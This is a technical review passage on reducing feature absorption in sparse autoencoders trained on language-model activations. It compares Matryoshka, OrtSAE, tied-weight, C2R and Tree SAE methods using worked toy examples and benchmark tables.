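The best-known alternative is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, named after Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order. A short list of latents at the start must reconstruct the activations without help from the rest, a longer list must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains the lengths of these lists and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

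$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term is the usual auxiliary loss that revives silent latents. With an L1 penalty, the loss at each level also penalizes the activations of that level's own latents. An ordinary SAE is the special case in which $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the full width.

In an ordinary SAE, the "starts with S" latent can be inactive on "short" because the "short" latent also adds the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. In a Matryoshka SAE, an inner level reconstructs the input using only the latents that come first in the order. If the "short" latent comes after those, leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short" causes an error in the inner level's reconstruction.

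A small example shows the effect. The parent feature "animal" occurs alone in 20% of inputs, with "cat" in another 10% and with "dog" in another 10%. The three directions are at right angles and every strength is 1. The SAE has three latents, its inner level contains only the first, and λ is 0.1. Ignoring shrinkage, the average losses are:

| Dictionary | Ordinary loss | Error of the first latent alone | Penalty on the first latent | Matryoshka loss |
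|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: animal; cat; dog | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.300 |
| Absorbed: animal, silent on cats and dogs; animal + cat; animal + dog | 0.048 | 0.400 | 0.020 | 0.468 |

Both full dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so the ordinary loss consists only of the penalty, which absorption lowers by a fifth. When only the first latent is used to reconstruct a cat, the true dictionary leaves out "cat", an error of 1, while the absorbed dictionary leaves out both "animal" and "cat", an error of 2. This extra error outweighs the reduction in the penalty, so the true dictionary has the lower total loss.

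The example also shows that the Matryoshka loss favors a hierarchy whether or not the data contain one. As in the earlier two-feature proof of absorption, the same activations could come from features that never occur together. The absorbed dictionary would then be correct, but the loss would still be lower with the general latent.

### What nesting changed

On synthetic data with a tree of 20 features, an ordinary SAE's latents for parent features did not fire when child features were present, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the latent for female words no longer fired on "Lily", which had a latent of its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent,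 but its latent for female words still fired on "Lily".

The main test used a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of 65,536 latents and inner levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0 values, putting the reconstructions back into the model worsened its predictions about equally with both types.

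Sparse probing gives some support for Matryoshka SAEs that doesn't depend on the absorption measure. A single Matryoshka latent detected labelled concepts better than a single BatchTopK latent at every L0 tested. The two kinds of SAE had similar interpretability scores.

Varying the strength of the nesting provides better evidence about cause than comparing two SAE types. Using three levels instead of five improved the model's predictions from the reconstruction but increased absorption. Using ten levels reduced absorption slightly but made those predictions much worse. Giving the full dictionary more weight had the same effect as using fewer levels. Less absorption therefore came with worse predictions, as expected if the ordinary loss rewards absorption.

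### The price of a narrow inner level

An inner level is a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge by mixing in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own. In the animal example, adding 0.28 of "cat" and 0.28 of "dog" to the first latent's direction lowers its error from 0.200 to 0.144 when it is used alone. The same change raises the full dictionary's error, because the latent then adds some cat and dog to inputs that contain neither. If both levels count equally and we ignore the penalty, total error is lowest when 0.19 of each is added.

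To reduce this problem, Chanin and colleagues give each level its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\big(\lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents. Hedging adds a positive share of the children to the parent's encoder direction, while absorption adds a negative share, so the right weight might make them cancel. In the animal example, an inner weight of 0.25 reduces the tilt to 0.09. But the weight has to stay above about 0.065, because below that the fully absorbed dictionary again has a lower loss than the true one.

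Chanin and colleagues also found that 0.25 worked well in a toy dataset with one parent and three children, where the SAE learned nearly perfect features. They could choose that value because they knew the true features. For Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with five levels and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, produced better sparse probing and splitting results than both the ordinary and the equally weighted SAE, and absorption stayed low.

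Bussmann and colleagues had recommended equal weights after trying weights proportional to the number of latents each level added. The two findings are compatible, because proportional weights would give the innermost of their usual five levels only about 6% of the outermost level's weight. Neither weighting removes the trade-off between hedging and absorption. Chanin and colleagues show that one weight per level can't always balance the two for every feature, and they suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

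### Pushing directions apart

A combination latent points partly along each of its components, and an absorbing latent points partly along the parent. This overlap suggests penalising similar decoder columns directly, as Till had proposed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add the following term to a BatchTopK SAE with $N$ latents:

$$\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_{j \neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

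The method penalises each latent for its similarity to its nearest neighbour. Comparing all pairs would be slow, so at each training step the method divides the latents at random into groups of about 8,000 and searches only within each group. In the absorbed animal dictionary, every column has a similarity of 0.71 to its nearest neighbour, so the penalty equals 0.5γ, while for the true dictionary it is zero. Like the penalties that Anders and colleagues tried, this one would not have helped with two colours and two shapes.

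At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 70, the penalty reduced absorption by 65%. The results at layer 20 were similar:

| SAE type | Explained variance | Average similarity to nearest latent | Variance a meta-SAE explains | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
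| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

OrtSAE lost less reconstruction quality than the Matryoshka SAE but left about six times as much absorption. One likely reason is that absorption can occur without a large overlap. The "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12 to the direction for S, and a penalty on squared similarities is very small at that value.

The two middle columns are weak evidence of recovery because the penalty directly reduces similarity to the nearest latent, and a meta-SAE can explain less of a set of decoder columns that share fewer directions. Korznikov and colleagues also report that 9% of OrtSAE's latents had no close counterpart in a BatchTopK SAE, while 1.5% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents had none in OrtSAE. They interpret OrtSAE's unmatched latents as new features, but the penalty rewards unusual directions whether or not they match features. In a later comparison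 by another team, 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents never fired, so some of the new directions may do nothing. The absorption rate is less directly tied to the penalty, since it depends on which latents fire. Sparse probing and causal editing did not improve.

Real features may also have similar directions. Neighbouring days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B are 44 to 60 degrees apart, so correct latents for them would have cosine similarities of 0.5 to 0.72, and OrtSAE would push them apart. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises every pairwise overlap, whereas OrtSAE penalises only the largest. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) assumes only that features at different levels of a hierarchy are nearly perpendicular, so features at the same level, such as Monday and Tuesday, could still overlap.

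### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption needs an encoder that differs from the decoder. The parent latent has to write the parent's direction but read that direction minus the child's, so that it is inactive when the child is present. With tied weights, each latent reads and writes the same direction, so a parent latent along $f_1$ has an activation of 1 whether or not the child is present. A child latent along $f_1 + f_2$ would then add the parent's direction a second time, leaving a squared error of 1.

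In toy data, this restriction removed absorption without any new term in the loss. It also worked when ten features were represented in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer exact. The wrong dictionary would still have had a lower loss, but the encoder could no longer implement it.

A short calculation shows that this protection is limited. A tied SAE can also rotate both latents by 45 degrees, to $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. An input with the parent alone then activates both latents at 0.71, and an input with both features activates only the second, at 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact. The L1 penalty is 1.41λ for either input, compared with λ and 2λ for the true directions. The rotated dictionary therefore has a lower average L1 penalty if the child accompanies the parent more than about 41% of the time. In the successful toy runs, the child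 accompanied the parent only 20% of the time.

Tying also prevents the encoder from tilting its directions to reduce interference between features in superposition. This may be part of why the fix did not transfer cleanly to a language model.

### Penalising a concept spread over several latents

An ordinary sparsity penalty treats each input separately. Suppose a feature of strength 1 occurs in 100 inputs. One latent can fire on all of them, or two latents with almost the same direction can fire on 50 each. In both cases the activations sum to 100 and one latent fires on each input, so neither an L1 penalty nor a TopK limit favours the single latent.

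*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by penalising each latent's total over a batch, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared activations. The single latent has a total of 10, while the two halves have 7.07 each, or 14.1 together. Applying this to every pair of latents would merge unrelated concepts, so the penalty covers only each latent and its nearest neighbour. It multiplies the pair's total by the square of their similarity, ignoring negative similarities. Like OrtSAE, it also pushes similar directions apart, most strongly for latents that fire often.

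They describe the method as having a theoretical guarantee against splitting and absorption, but the guarantee is conditional. In their two-latent analysis, the batch total is lowest when the child latent takes over a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}}$$

of the parent. $A$ is the parent's summed squared activation on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the same sum for the child's own part. The median ratio in their trained SAEs was about 82, which puts the lowest point at roughly 10% absorption instead of zero. In 88.1% of the pairs they checked, absorption was above its lowest point, so the total did push it down.

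Over five training runs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 100 active latents, C2R's absorption averaged 0.066, compared with 0.191 for BatchTopK, 0.082 for OrtSAE and 0.036 for Matryoshka. The ranges for C2R and OrtSAE overlapped. In Jin and colleagues' own results, Matryoshka had clearly less absorption than C2R, although they describe C2R as consistently best on absorption in these runs.

As the penalty's strength rose from 0.1 to 5, absorption fell from 0.193 to 0.059, while a score for how well the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions stayed at 0.963. The score dropped only at a strength of 10, to 0.952. If the absorbed dictionary had a much lower ordinary loss, the score should have dropped sooner and further. At this L0, many dictionaries seem to reconstruct about equally well, and the penalty selects among them.

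### An explicit tree

The most direct way to impose a hierarchy is to build it into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) assigns each latent at most one parent and lets it fire only when that parent fires. Its loss also requires the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the input on their own, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, it moves latents that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors.

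On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than TopK and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs. The nested loss could therefore account for most of this improvement without the tree. Tree SAEs also reconstructed better than both, which is surprising for a method that adds restrictions. The encoder may be more capable because the rule about parents gives each latent a second condition for firing. Many latents never fired, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

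Cao and colleagues' most useful finding is that one latent can be active whenever another is without being its parent. One latent responded mainly to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". It was also active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so by the usual test it was the political latent's parent. But it fired only weakly on those words and had no connection with their meaning. Cao and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child fires, and also required both latents' decoder columns to be among the five most similar to the probe's direction. More pairs from Tree SAEs passed than from other types of SAE, though some still failed.

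A strict tree doesn't fit some of the cases described earlier. A latent for Einstein would need several parents, such as "German" and "scientist". The absorbing latent for "st" anywhere in a word is not a child of "starts with S", and making it one would stop it from firing on "isStatic".

### What each change assumes

| Change | What it assumes about natural features | Features it could distort |
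|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | General features explain much of the activations and stay present beside specific ones | Correlated features without a hierarchy |
| OrtSAE | Different features have nearly perpendicular directions | Related features, such as neighbouring weekdays |
| Tied weights | The direction that best detects a feature is also the one it contributes | Features that interfere with each other |
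| C2R | One latent should represent a concept on every input where it occurs | Separate features with similar directions |
| Tree SAE | Every specific feature has one parent that is always present with it | Features with several parents or partial overlaps |

Most of these assumptions describe how features relate to each other, which the ordinary loss doesn't measure. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU mainly change how many latents can be active and which ones are kept. The method in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) does the same. It chooses the number of active latents for each input so that the size of the latent activations matches the size of the input.

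Changing how an SAE enforces sparsity can affect absorption, but not in a consistent direction. In the OrtSAE comparison, BatchTopK absorbed less than ReLU on both Gemma and Llama-3-8B, whereas Zhang, Lin and colleagues had found more absorption in TopK than in ReLU autoencoders at low L0. Matryoshka, OrtSAE and C2R keep BatchTopK's sparsity limit but add other assumptions, and all three reduced absorption in every model where researchers compared them with plain BatchTopK. Absorption therefore depends on more than how an SAE enforces sparsity.

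### Recovery or a better score?

A lower absorption rate shows that fewer general latents have gaps of the kind the test looks for. It doesn't count false alarms, so a latent that fired on every word would never miss one that began with its letter. Jin and colleagues provide a clear warning in a test of two cruder versions of their penalty, each from a single run:

| SAE | Absorption rate | Average similarity to nearest latent | Preservation of predictions | Interpretability score |
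|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.960 | 0.921 |
| C2R | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.963 | 0.924 |
| C2R applied to all pairs | 0.026 | 0.566 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| C2R without the similarity weight | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.844 | 0.987 |

Both cruder versions had less absorption than C2R, but their latents overlapped more than BatchTopK's and their reconstructions preserved less of what the model used. The SAE with the worst reconstruction had the highest interpretability score. Anyone who chose an SAE by absorption and interpretability alone would have picked one of the cruder versions.

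Known features provide a stricter test, and Matryoshka SAEs have had mixed results on it. They recovered the synthetic tree, but that dataset had exactly the structure their loss assumes. On the larger synthetic benchmark described earlier, they came first in one team's comparison and last in another's. Bussmann and colleagues also tested them on a small model trained to play chess, where the pieces on the board provide a list of known properties. The latents matched those properties no better than those of four other SAE types, and slightly worse when more than about 150 latents were active. The researchers give less weight to this result because the model has only 512 dimensions, so 150 latents are a large share of its capacity. Board positions may also lack the kind of hierarchy that nesting protects, which would explain the result if the method helps only where its assumption holds.

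Matryoshka SAEs still learn redundant latents that vary between training runs, according to Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), who try to extract a stable core in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. After each run, they estimate how much each latent in the innermost level affects Gemma-2-2B's next-word predictions. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect, copy only its encoder directions into a new SAE and train everything else from scratch. After seven rounds, 197 of about 65,000 latents were in both of the last two selections.

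Unlike the other methods, this selection depends on what the model does with the activations. But the copied directions stay frozen during each new run, so their survival shows only that they remained useful for the predictions. Repeating the whole procedure from different starting SAEs would show whether it finds the same 197.
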